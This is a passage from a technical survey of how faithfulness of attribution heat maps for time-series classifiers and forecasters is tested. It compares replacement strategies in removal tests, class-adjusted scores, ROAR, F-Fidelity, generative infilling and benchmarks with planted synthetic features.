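*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) turns the comparison with controls into a pass rule. Its maps rank the 128 most recent time steps, called lags, by their importance to 72-step forecasts from MOMENT, a large pretrained model. For each future step, the software replaces the top-ranked lags with the channel's mean. The map passes if the forecast changes by at least a set fraction α of its own size, and by at least γ times as much as when the software replaces random and bottom-ranked lags. If γ is 1.5 and replacing the control lags changes the forecast by 0.10, replacing the top lags must change it by at least 0.15. When the forecast is close to zero, even a small change meets the first condition,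 so whether the map passes depends mostly on the comparison with the control.

The table gives the percentage of future steps that pass on four datasets. For the weather data, it also gives the average change in the forecast (AOPC) and the gap, which is that change minus the change from removing bottom-ranked lags.

| Method | Transformer | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather | Weather AOPC | Weather gap |
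|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Attention | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 | 0.092 | −0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| Semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 | 0.160 | 0.145 |

On the weather data, attention has the second-highest AOPC, but its gap is slightly negative, so replacing the lags it ranks lowest changes the forecast just as much as replacing those it ranks highest. A MoRF curve alone can therefore also mislead for a forecasting model. Attention still passes at 54% of the steps, which shows that even a pass rate with controls can mislead on its own.

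*NVExplain* proposes semantic flow, a method that measures how far the model's internal state moves as the input window slides forward. Semantic flow wins or ties on three of the four datasets, but its formula makes it unclear what the test measured. Each lag's score is a running total of terms that cannot be negative, and the final softmax preserves the order of the scores, so apart from ties, the ranking of the lags is the same for every recording and every model. The published map concentrates on recent lags, so this fixed order is presumably newest first. If the software follows the formula, ranking the lags by age would give the same pass rates without looking inside the network. The results would then show that MOMENT relies on recent values.

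Tests on forecasters should therefore include a control that ranks the points from newest to oldest. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, takes a similar precaution by never removing the latest value of the target variable. Its model copies that value straight to the output, so any map that ranked it first would look faithful if the test removed it. The paper also compares integrated gradients with a ranking by the size of the inputs, which is a sensible control for any method that multiplies by the input.

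Averages over many series are weak evidence about any one map. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that, on average over 30 series, masking points in order of importance moved the forecasts clearly faster than random masking, but the standard deviation between series was about as large as the mean effect. To judge the map for one product, a shop manager would need the removal curves for that product.

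## Choosing what replaces the removed points

A removal test has to replace each removed point with another number, because the network needs a value at every time step and no number stands for missing data.

In a standardised series, zero is the average measurement. The tall spikes of an ECG pull the average above the flat baseline, which may then lie at about −0.3. Replacing the T wave with zeros therefore creates a flat segment 0.3 above the baseline, with a new edge at each end. A network that responds to edges or raised segments may react to this segment rather than to the missing wave. Overwriting single points disrupts the series even more. If the values 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 become 1.2, 0 and 1.4, the series gains an artificial downward spike.

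Replacing the removed points with noise avoids the flat stretch that a constant would leave, but it adds high frequencies. In a smooth standardised series whose neighbouring values correlate at 0.99, the step from one value to the next has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.14. In independent noise with the same variance, it is √2, or about 1.41, ten times as large.

Replacing the removed points with their local mean disturbs the series less, but it may leave the evidence in place. Suppose the ST segment is 0.5 too high over 40 samples, and the software replaces 10 of them with their own mean. That mean is also 0.5 too high, so the elevation remains.

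A mild replacement can therefore fail to remove the evidence, while a harsh one can lower the model's output wherever it is placed, as in the earlier example. The output drops in the harsh case because the altered series is unlike anything in the training data, which is called distribution shift.

The table lists common replacements, with formulas from Baer and colleagues and from Šimić and colleagues. In the formulas, xᵢ is the original value at time i, and the gap runs from point a to point b.

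| Replacement | New value at time i | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | a real measurement; creates edges |
| Recording mean | mean of all x | same as zero in a standardised series |
| Local mean | mean of x over a short window | keeps raised levels and slow trends |
| Padding | the value just before a | flat stretch with a jump at its end |
| Linear interpolation | straight line between the intact neighbours | keeps trends |
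| Neighbouring stretch | copy of the equally long stretch before a | may copy the same evidence back |
| Gaussian noise | random draw with the recording's mean and standard deviation | adds high frequencies |
| Uniform noise | random draw between the recording's minimum and maximum | same, with more extreme values |
| Opposite | −xᵢ | keeps all timing and frequencies |
| Inverse | max(x) − xᵢ | same, and shifts the level |
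| Laplace | xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ | amplifies fast noise |
| Gaussian blur | weighted mean of nearby values | removes only fine detail |

The inverse replacement turns the shape upside down and also shifts its level. In a series with a mean of 0 and a maximum of 3, the inverted values have a mean of 3, so an overwritten stretch typically jumps to the level of the tallest peak. The Laplace replacement multiplies a sine wave with a period of P samples by −(2 − 2 cos(2π/P)). This factor is −0.016 for a period of 50 samples, so slow waves almost vanish. For a period of 2 it is −4, so noise that alternates from sample to sample becomes four times as large.

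### How much the choice matters

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023), Schlegel and Keim compared 16 replacement strategies. They overwrote the highest-scored points first, then lowered the threshold step by step, counting the steps until the predicted label changed. Baer and colleagues report that, for most datasets, no strategy changed the predicted label for more than about 60% of the recordings. Šimić and colleagues note that the study used only one network per dataset and that the networks were small and overfitted, so the exact figure may not hold for other networks.

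A limit not far above one half is unsurprising in a balanced two-class task. If the network assigns every heavily overwritten series to the same class, recordings that already belong to that class will usually keep their label, no matter how good the map is.

Šimić and colleagues (2025) compared 23 replacements. They rated each replacement by the highest score that any explanation method achieved with it on their combined index, the Consistency-Magnitude Index (CMI). The table shows the best replacement for several combinations of data and network, and the last column gives the rating of the worst replacement. The results use blocks of 2.5% of the series and are averaged over five trained networks.

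| Dataset | Network | Best replacement | Its CMI | Worst CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | linear interpolation | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| FordB | ResNet | local mean | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Wafer | ResNet | Laplace | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Fetal ECG | ResNet | preceding stretch | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Fetal ECG | InceptionTime | zero | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Fetal ECG | LSTM | stretches from both sides | 0.77 | 0.26 |
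| Fetal ECG | Fully connected | half signal, half noise | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Fetal ECG | Vision transformer | recording mean | 0.77 | 0.01 |

With a poor replacement, no explanation method appears to work, even on a network for which a better replacement gives 0.81. The best replacement depends on the network as well as the data. ResNet and InceptionTime are both convolutional and reached similar accuracy on the fetal ECGs, yet different replacements work best for each. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on what the network has learned to use. It also depends on block size. On FordA, replacements copied from neighbouring stretches were best with small blocks, but their index fell by 0.32 with blocks of 10%.

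When little is known about the data or the network, the recommended defaults are zero, the recording mean and Laplace. On smooth standardised series, however, these three give almost the same replacement, so a study that uses only them effectively tests one. The mean is zero, and Laplace turns slow waves into values near zero. For InceptionTime on the fetal ECGs, the three score 0.7155, 0.7155 and 0.7136.

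Smoothing filters did worst overall because they preserve the trends in the data. Gaussian blur did much better on FordA and FordB, where the model may rely partly on the fine detail that blurring removes.

A high best CMI shows that some map separated the points into two groups with different effects, but not that the replacement removed information cleanly. On Wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip production used for anomaly detection, some of the highest scores went to harsh replacements. These included values 100 times as large as any in the recording, which Šimić and colleagues had added as examples of bad choices. Such values also scored well, though erratically, with fully connected networks, perhaps because those networks had overfitted. An untrained ResNet never scored above 0.006 on FordA, so a high score does at least require a network that has learned something.

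To rank explanation methods, Šimić and colleagues average each method's rank over several replacements, weighting each replacement by the square of its best CMI. In their toy example, feature ablation ranks first with uniform noise and third with the recording mean. The best CMI is 0.0491 with noise and 0.4506 with the mean, so the mean gets 84 times as much weight and feature ablation's average rank is 2.98. The weighting keeps a useless replacement from distorting the result, but it also hides disagreement between replacements, because the final ranking may depend almost entirely on one of them.

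They demonstrated the procedure on the Epilepsy dataset, in which a three-axis motion sensor on the right hand records seizures, walking, running and sawing. They chose five replacements: zero, Laplace, uniform noise, padding and Gaussian blur. Zero and uniform noise both allowed high CMI values. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, was consistently second. Feature ablation, which ranked first overall on the five single-channel datasets, did not do so here. Anyone choosing a method for a new network therefore has to repeat the comparison rather than rely on the general ranking.

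### When one class does not respond

An average over all recordings can look good even if the test works for only one class. Baer and colleagues examined this with a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each of four datasets: FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes. They drew 300 test series per class and computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion. They overwrote up to half of each series in steps of 2%, using six common replacements and a range of constants from −2 to 2.

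Their class-adjusted score subtracts a penalty from the mean degradation score. For C classes with mean scores DS₁ to DS_C,

$$DS_{\text{adj}}=\overline{DS}-\alpha\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\overline{DS}_i-\overline{DS}_j\big|$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Baer and colleagues set it to 1. With two classes, the penalty Δ is half the difference between their scores. Suppose one class scores 0.50 and the other 0.02. The mean is 0.26 and the penalty is 0.24, so the adjusted score is 0.02. With α = 1 and two classes of equal size, the adjusted score always equals the lower class score.

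The table shows the results for occlusion maps of InceptionTime.

| Dataset | Zero: mean | Zero: adjusted | Gaussian noise: mean | Gaussian noise: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.141 | 0.002 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | −0.204 | −0.419 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 | −0.036 | −0.091 |

On FordA, occlusion had the highest mean of the five methods when zeros replaced the removed points. The adjusted score shows that this result came from one class, which must have scored about 0.41, while the other scored about zero. On Wafer, the same maps score well with zeros but worse than random with noise. The maps and the network did not change, so the replacement alone caused the reversal.

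Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. If a flat stretch at zero is typical of class 0, replacing points in a class 0 series with zeros would strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it. Their results with constant replacement values fit this explanation. For occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the adjusted score ranged from −0.423 with a replacement value of −1.5 to 0.056 with a value of 1.

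Šimić and colleagues also found differences between classes but offer another reason. They write that on FordA, ResNet needs fewer time points to detect an engine symptom than to rule one out, so removing a few points changes a "symptom" prediction faster. The two explanations could both hold, and running a series made entirely of the replacement values through the network helps to separate them. If the network assigns "no symptom" a 99% probability for a series of zeros, replacing points with zeros can hardly lower that class's probability, however concentrated its evidence is.

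When 90% of the recordings belong to one class, the adjusted score no longer equals the lower of the two class scores. If the larger class scores 0.50 and the smaller 0.02, the overall mean is 0.452 and the adjusted score is 0.212, which hides the failure on the smaller class. If the class scores are reversed, the mean is 0.068 and the adjusted score is −0.172, although neither class has a negative score. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the same number of series from each class.

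The penalty also weakens as the number of classes grows. If six of seven classes score 0.60 and one scores zero, the mean is 0.514, the penalty is only 0.086 and the adjusted score is 0.429. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may underestimate the effect on ElectricDevices. Reporting each class's score in a table avoids both problems.

### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) for images in 2019. For each explanation method, ROAR computes maps for the training and test data, overwrites the highest-scored points in both and trains a new network on the altered training data. If accuracy on the altered test data falls sharply, the removed points carried information about the label. Distribution shift is less likely to explain the fall because the new network saw similar gaps during training.

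The procedure is expensive. Comparing 12 methods at five removal levels takes 60 training runs, or 300 with five seeds each.

A more basic objection is that ROAR does not test the original network. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that a network trained on altered data need not use the same features as the original. In the earlier example, an abnormality appears in two ECG leads. If the original network uses only the first lead, a faithful map marks that lead and ROAR overwrites it. The new network then learns to use the second lead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted points contain information that is missing elsewhere in the data.

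*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the pattern of removed points can also carry information about the class. If a map marks the start of every normal recording and the end of every abnormal one, the new network can classify a series by where its points were removed. Accuracy then stays high even if the removal destroyed all the original evidence.

### Training with random removals from the start

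Turbé and colleagues avoid a second network by training the first one with the kind of noise used in the removal test. In each training batch, they overwrite a random share of the series, between 0 and 80%, with standard Gaussian noise in blocks of 1 to 7 steps. The test later writes the same kind of noise over the points that a map highlights.

They trained a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer on each of three datasets. One was FordA, and another contained 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, of which 1,857 showed right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction. For each ECG, the networks received one average heartbeat per lead.

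The third dataset was synthetic. Each series has six channels of 500 steps, and every channel contains a slow sine wave with a random frequency between 2 and 5. The software picks two channels and adds to each, at a random position, a faster sine wave that lasts 100 steps and has a frequency between 10 and 50. Each of the other four channels has a 50% chance of containing a square wave as a distraction. The label depends on whether the two fast frequencies add up to at least 60, so the network has to measure both and combine them. Because the positions of the fast waves are known, these data also allow the direct comparisons in the next section.

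The main metric uses the relative fall in the class probability S. If x̄ is the altered series, the fall is

$$\tilde S=\frac{S(x)-S(\bar x)}{S(x)}$$

The software overwrites points with positive scores, highest first, and computes the area under the curve of S̃ against the share of all points overwritten. A larger area is better. Once no positive scores remain, the curve stays flat to 100%, so methods that cause a large fall with few points get a larger area. The table shows this area for two of the networks. DeepLiftShap is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many reference inputs, here 50 test series.

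| Method | CNN, synthetic | CNN, FordA | CNN, ECG | Transformer, synthetic | Transformer, FordA | Transformer, ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.757 | 0.499 | 0.341 | 0.943 | 0.650 | 0.619 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.717 | 0.487 | 0.465 | 0.800 | 0.330 | 0.539 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.659 | 0.485 | 0.313 | 0.929 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.025 | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
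| Random | 0.312 | 0.214 | 0.047 | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding points in random orders, came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. KernelSHAP estimates the same values differently, but it ranked below random maps in four of the nine. Its weak results here and in the comparison by Šimić and colleagues are therefore probably due to estimating from limited samples rather than to a flaw in Shapley values.

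A second metric also takes account of the lowest-scored points. It combines the area A for the top points with the area B for the bottom points:

$$F1\tilde S=\frac{A\,(1-B)}{A+(1-B)}$$

This resembles a harmonic mean but lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect map scores 0.5 rather than 1. On the convolutional network, DeepLiftShap ranked first on all three datasets under this metric, but only on the ECGs under the main metric. The choice of metric can therefore change which method ranks first, even when the replacement stays the same.

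Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the scores were proportional to the points' effect on the prediction. If the top points hold 40% of the total positive score, overwriting them should produce 40% of the drop caused by overwriting every positive point. No method's scores were proportional in this way. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work better as a ranking than as shares of the prediction.

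If a network was trained with random gaps from the start, the test examines the original network. But Šimić and colleagues object that users who must explain an existing network often cannot retrain it. Training with gaps also changes what the network learns, since it encourages the network to rely on several pieces of evidence. Turbé and colleagues write that distribution shift cannot explain the fall in their tests. That claim is probably too strong. A map may lead the software to overwrite a whole 100-step wave, but the random blocks used in training are at most seven steps long and rarely merge into such a long gap.

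Differences between classes can also remain after this training. A well-calibrated network that receives only noise should output the class frequencies in its training data. In the ECG dataset, these are about 27% for bundle branch block and 73% for its absence. Even a perfect map would therefore score lower on recordings without the block, because the relative fall from near certainty can reach only about 0.27 for them, compared with about 0.73 for recordings with the block.

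### Fine-tuning a copy and removing less

Zheng and colleagues propose F-Fidelity, a compromise that needs less computation. It continues training a copy of the network on series with up to a fraction β of their points removed at random. Because the removals do not depend on any heat map, the pattern of gaps cannot reveal the class. The same copy can be used to compare all explanation methods.

The test then removes a random part of the highlighted points, up to the limit used in fine-tuning the copy. Suppose a series has 1,000 points, the map highlights 400, and the test would normally remove half of them, or 200. If β is 0.1, the limit is 100 points, so the software removes 100 of the 400 at random, repeats the draw and records the average fall in accuracy. It does the same for the points that are not highlighted.

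To validate the metric, Zheng and colleagues took integrated gradients maps and replaced growing shares of the scores with noise. A sound metric should rank the maps from least to most noisy. They ran this test with an LSTM on two time-series datasets. PAM contains 534 recordings of eight human activities, with 17 sensor channels and 600 time steps. Boiler contains 400 short recordings for detecting mechanical faults, with 20 channels and 36 time steps.

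On PAM, all the metrics recovered the correct order when Zheng and colleagues averaged over removal levels from 5% to 95%. On Boiler, all of them did well when the highlighted points were removed, but they differed when the rest were removed. In that second test, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for limited random removal without fine-tuning and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. Limited random removal and fine-tuning therefore both seem to help. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one type of network and one explanation method. Treating the order as correct also means assuming that the undamaged maps were faithful enough for noise to make them worse.

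F-Fidelity can also estimate how many points matter. Under idealised assumptions, Zheng and colleagues proved that the score rises as the highlighted set grows, until the set contains every point in the most influential group. After that, the score is certain to fall only beyond a size that depends on the removal settings, which is 0.1 × 1,000/0.5 = 200 points in the example above. If only 50 points matter, the theorem allows a peak anywhere between 50 and 200.

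The test examines the fine-tuned copy, not the network in use. The two networks may be similar, but fine-tuning with random gaps can make the copy rely on a second ECG lead that the original did not use. Comparing both networks' outputs on intact recordings would reveal only some of these changes. Overwriting each lead in turn, as suggested earlier for retrained networks, is a better check.

### Filling the gap with generated data

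A generative model can fill the gap with realistic data without changing the network. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a series into named regions, such as the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and describes each by a few features, including its level, trend and peak. To remove a region, it draws these features from reference data and generates a matching curve that joins smoothly to the values on either side. It then scores the regions with Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features.

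Menadjiev and colleagues recognised that a test using the same generated replacements as their own method, GRAIL, would favour it, so they scored every method twice, once with generated replacements and once with a plain splice that need not look realistic. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between a region's score and the network's response to removing that region. The table gives results for GRAIL and three of the 12 methods they compared it with. WindowSHAP computes Shapley values for windows of time.

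| Method | Synthetic, generated | Synthetic, spliced | ECG, generated | ECG, spliced | FordA, generated | FordA, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 |
| WindowSHAP | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 | −0.019 | 0.406 |

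On the synthetic data, GRAIL is far ahead with generated curves but has a negative correlation with splices, while the other methods show the reverse. With splices, another method scored higher than GRAIL on all six datasets, which contradicts the claim by Menadjiev and colleagues that GRAIL still wins on real data under this replacement. The samples were small, with 100 heartbeats for the ECG data and 20 to 30 series for each of the other datasets.

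It is uncertain how realistic the generated curves are. Menadjiev and colleagues found that real values did not fall within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should. The mismatch was clear even on data where GRAIL appeared most faithful, so a high faithfulness score does not show that the generator's curves are realistic. In an experiment on the synthetic data, they also replaced the generator, a Gaussian process, with a small neural network. GRAIL's correlation with generated replacements fell from 0.662 to 0.610, while its correlation with splices rose from −0.092 to 0.335. Computing a full GRAIL explanation took 17.9 seconds per heartbeat.

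This approach tests the original network, but the result depends on what counts as a normal replacement for the generator. By default, GRAIL draws the features of a missing region from a group of normal recordings, so its scores measure the effect of deviations from normal. If a region already looks normal, replacing it changes little, even if the network relies on it to rule out disease. Šimić and colleagues caution more generally that a generator trained only on the data may not remove the property that the network learned to use.

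### Reporting more than one replacement

Any replacement can give misleading results, so a removal test should use several that fail in different ways. For a standardised series, a reasonable set is the recording mean, a copy of a neighbouring stretch and noise. If a generator is available, its curves can be a fourth replacement. The main result should come from the unaltered network, with results from retrained or fine-tuned versions as supporting evidence.

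For each replacement, the report should give the degradation score for each predicted class, next to the score of a random map. It should also give the network's output for a series made up only of the replacement, to show which classes' scores the test could never have lowered.

If the ranking of explanation methods changes with the values used to replace the removed points, the test has not identified a best method. For an InceptionTime model on the Wafer dataset, Baer and colleagues found that occlusion ranked first of five methods when the replacement was zeros and last when it was Gaussian noise, a reversal that testing only one of the two would have missed.

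## Testing explanation methods on data with planted features

Researchers generate artificial series in which a pattern planted at a known place determines the class. They then train a network on these series and measure how well each heat map marks that place. This test leaves the series intact, whereas a removal test has to alter the recording, so its result depends on the replacement value.

### Building the test set

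*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that automates these steps. Each series is a sum, x = n + f, where n is a background signal and f is the planted feature, which is zero outside its time window. The package records the window as a mask, with 1 for every planted point and 0 elsewhere. In Baer's example, the background is 100 steps of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Series in class 0 contain a bell-shaped pulse, and series in class 1 contain an oscillation with a period of 10 steps. Both features have an amplitude of 3 and last 30 steps.

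The software places the window at a random position in each series. If the pulse always came early and the oscillation late, a network could classify a series by checking whether anything happens in the first half. With fixed positions, an explanation method that always coloured the same region could also score well without reflecting the model.

The next step is to check that the network has learned the task, because a network that guesses uses no evidence for a heat map to show. Published benchmarks usually require a test accuracy of 90% or 95%. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the network relies on the planted feature, since the generated data may contain other clues to the class. Baer warns that a network can use systematic differences in signal statistics between the classes as shortcuts.

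Standardising each series can create such a shortcut. Suppose every series has 150 points of noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a step of height 2 that lasts 30 points in class 0 and 60 points in class 1. The background has a mean of zero in both classes before standardisation, but a lower mean in class 1 than in class 0 afterwards.

| | Class 0 (short step) | Class 1 (long step) |
|---|---|---|
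| Mean of the series | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Background level after standardising | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| Step level after standardising | 1.25 | 0.86 |

A network can now often tell the classes apart from the background level alone, although the mask marks no background points. Researchers can detect such leaks by training a second classifier on a short stretch of background from each series. If that classifier does better than chance, the mask is incomplete.

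### Marking a map against the mask

The example below has ten time steps, three of them planted.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Baer's package includes these four measures:

- The pointing game checks whether the highest score lies inside the mask. Here it does, at step 4.
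- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score inside the mask, here 1.65/3.00 = 0.55.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scored points as there are planted points and counts how many lie in the mask, here two out of three.
- AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. The software lowers a threshold from the highest score to the lowest. At each threshold, precision is the share of selected points that are planted, and recall is the share of planted points selected.

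In the example, the planted points rank first, third and sixth, so precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The mean of these values, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.72.

Random maps have an expected AUC-PR of about p, the share of the series that the feature fills, known as its prevalence. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore use a corrected score:

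$$\text{AUC-PR}'=\frac{\text{AUC-PR}-p}{1-p}$$

An AUC-PR of 0.55 rescales to (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.25 if the feature fills 40% of the series, and to (0.55 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.44 if it fills 20%. Zero means no better than random, and negative values mean worse. The other three measures need a similar comparison. For example, when the feature fills 40% of the series, a random map hits it 40% of the time in the pointing game.

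AUC-PR depends only on the order of the scores. A map with 0.51 at every planted point and 0.50 everywhere else has a perfect AUC-PR, even though it would look almost uniform when plotted. The share of the total score that lies inside the mask reveals this problem, because it would be only about 30% if the feature fills 30% of the series. However, this share can exceed 1 when some scores are negative. If the scores add up to +3 inside the mask and −2 outside, the share is 3/1 = 3, so the software should use only positive scores to calculate it.

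### The right moment but the wrong channel

The founding benchmark for time series comes from *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, in which Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 synthetic datasets. Most of the series have 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. Seven processes generate the background values, including Gaussian noise and an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier ones. The software then plants a feature in one region of the series. In most arrangements, it adds 1 to every value in that region for one class and subtracts 1 for the other. The region may be a box in the middle, a box whose position varies, a few time steps or a few channels. Large boxes cover more than 35% of the values in a series, and the smallest regions cover less than 5%.

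The researchers compared ten explanation methods and a random control on four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM variant with attention to earlier inputs, a TCN and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. The architecture affected precision and recall most, while the methods differed little from one another and were often close to random.

Most methods found the right time steps but could not pick out the right channels within them. When one channel had a high score at a time step, nearly all the others did too, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. A convolutional network that treated the same grid as a picture gave accurate maps, as did the single-channel TCN mentioned earlier. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the maps fail when time and channels are present together, and left the mechanism as an open question.

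This may be partly because a TCN applies the same filter weights at every time step. If the planted box can move across the channels, the filters need weights on all the channels where it might appear. The gradient can then be large for a channel that does not contain the pattern in a given series. A heat map of these gradients is scored as wrong against the mask, even though it correctly describes the network's sensitivity.

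Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), scores time steps and channels separately. For each time step, it sets all channels at that step to zero, recomputes the map and adds up the absolute changes in its scores to get the step's relevance. For each time step whose relevance is above a threshold, it then does the same with one channel at a time and multiplies the two totals to get the final score. With plain gradients on a TCN, TSR raised the area under their weighted precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box. It did not help SmoothGrad. It is also slow. If 10 of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, it needs 1 + 50 + 10 × 50 = 551 maps instead of one.

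Later results were less favourable. In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) generated 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets by the same recipe, trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on each, and kept the networks with more than 90% accuracy. The plain methods had slightly better rank accuracy without TSR. On single-channel data, TSR improved the mass accuracy of the gradient method but worsened that of Gradient SHAP. No method beat the plain gradient and occlusion methods overall, and every method located the planted features less well in multichannel data. Rank accuracy was higher than mass accuracy on average, so the maps tended to rank planted points highly while spreading much of the total score elsewhere. *WinTSR* (2024) extends rescaling to windows of time and applies it to newer architectures, including a forecaster based on a language model.

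Distractors make the task harder. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built four datasets whose masks mark only the segments that define the class, not the distractors or context shifts. The plain gradient did worse than random on both datasets with context shifts. On one of them, its AUC-PR was 0.148, compared with 0.199 for random scores and 0.256 for integrated gradients. On a dataset with one kind of distractor, the gradient reached 0.512 and integrated gradients 0.734, compared with 0.392 for random scores. The low scores with context shifts could mean that gradients describe the network badly or that the network relied on the unmarked context, and the mask alone is not enough to tell which.

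### Planted-feature marks and removal scores disagree

Researchers can also use synthetic data to check the removal test itself. They know the process that generated the background, so they can overwrite points with new samples from it, which greatly reduces distribution shift. Ismail and colleagues did this and found that a steep fall in accuracy was a poor indicator of a correct map. In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall.

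Baer and colleagues examined the disagreement more closely, after finding on real data that removal scores can differ sharply between classes. They planted one of four shapes in noise with a standard deviation of 1. If A is the amplitude, L the length in time steps and t the time since the start of the window, the shapes are:

| Shape | Formula inside the window |
|---|---|
| Level shift | A |
| Pulse | A·exp(−(t − L/2)²/(2σ²)), with σ = L/6 |
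| Sine wave | A·sin(2πt/10) |
| Trend | A·t/(L − 1) |

In each dataset, both classes contained the same shape and differed only in its amplitude or its length. In the amplitude contrast, A was 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and the feature lasted 60 of the 150 steps in both. In the length contrast, it lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, with A = 2 in both. Four shapes and two contrasts gave eight datasets, each with 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series.

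They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. They then computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, and scored each map by corrected AUC-PR and by the degradation score. For the degradation score, they replaced one point at a time with zeros or Gaussian noise, stopping after as many points as the planted feature contained.

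Averaged over methods and networks, the corrected AUC-PR was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The rank correlation between the two scores, computed for each series and then averaged by dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A researcher using only the degradation score would usually have concluded that the maps were better for the class where they located the feature less well.

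The averages hide a large difference between the networks. The table shows integrated gradients on two datasets, with Gaussian noise as the replacement.

| Dataset | Network | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 | Degradation, class 0 | Degradation, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, amplitude | ResNet | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.551 | −0.072 |
| Sine, amplitude | InceptionTime | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.383 | 0.412 |
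| Trend, amplitude | ResNet | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.391 | −0.020 |
| Trend, amplitude | InceptionTime | 0.451 | 0.588 | 0.181 | 0.331 |

Both marks favour class 1 for InceptionTime, but they contradict each other for ResNet. Occlusion shows the same split on these two datasets. The two marks also agreed for InceptionTime on pulses of different length, where the degradation score, averaged over all methods and both replacements, was 0.42 for class 1 and 0.12 for class 0.

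One possible reason is that every training series contained a pattern, so the networks were never trained to classify series without one. If ResNet assigns patternless series to class 1, overwriting the pattern in a class 1 series can hardly lower that class's probability. Running background noise alone through both networks would test this. The replacement noise also matched the background poorly. Baer and colleagues gave it a standard deviation of 1 to imitate the background, but standardising the series had already reduced the background's standard deviation, to about 0.75 in a series with 60 steps of a sine wave of amplitude 2.

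Baer and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods really perform differently on the two classes. That is plausible for the amplitude contrast, because a feature half as high is harder to separate from noise. For the length contrast, the difference may instead come from the mask. The first 30 steps of a long sine wave look the same as a short one, so they cannot be evidence for the short class (class 0). The wave's early end identifies that class, and the evidence for it lies at the wave's edges and in the background around it. A faithful map for that class might give the planted points negative scores.

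### Does the network use the whole planted region?

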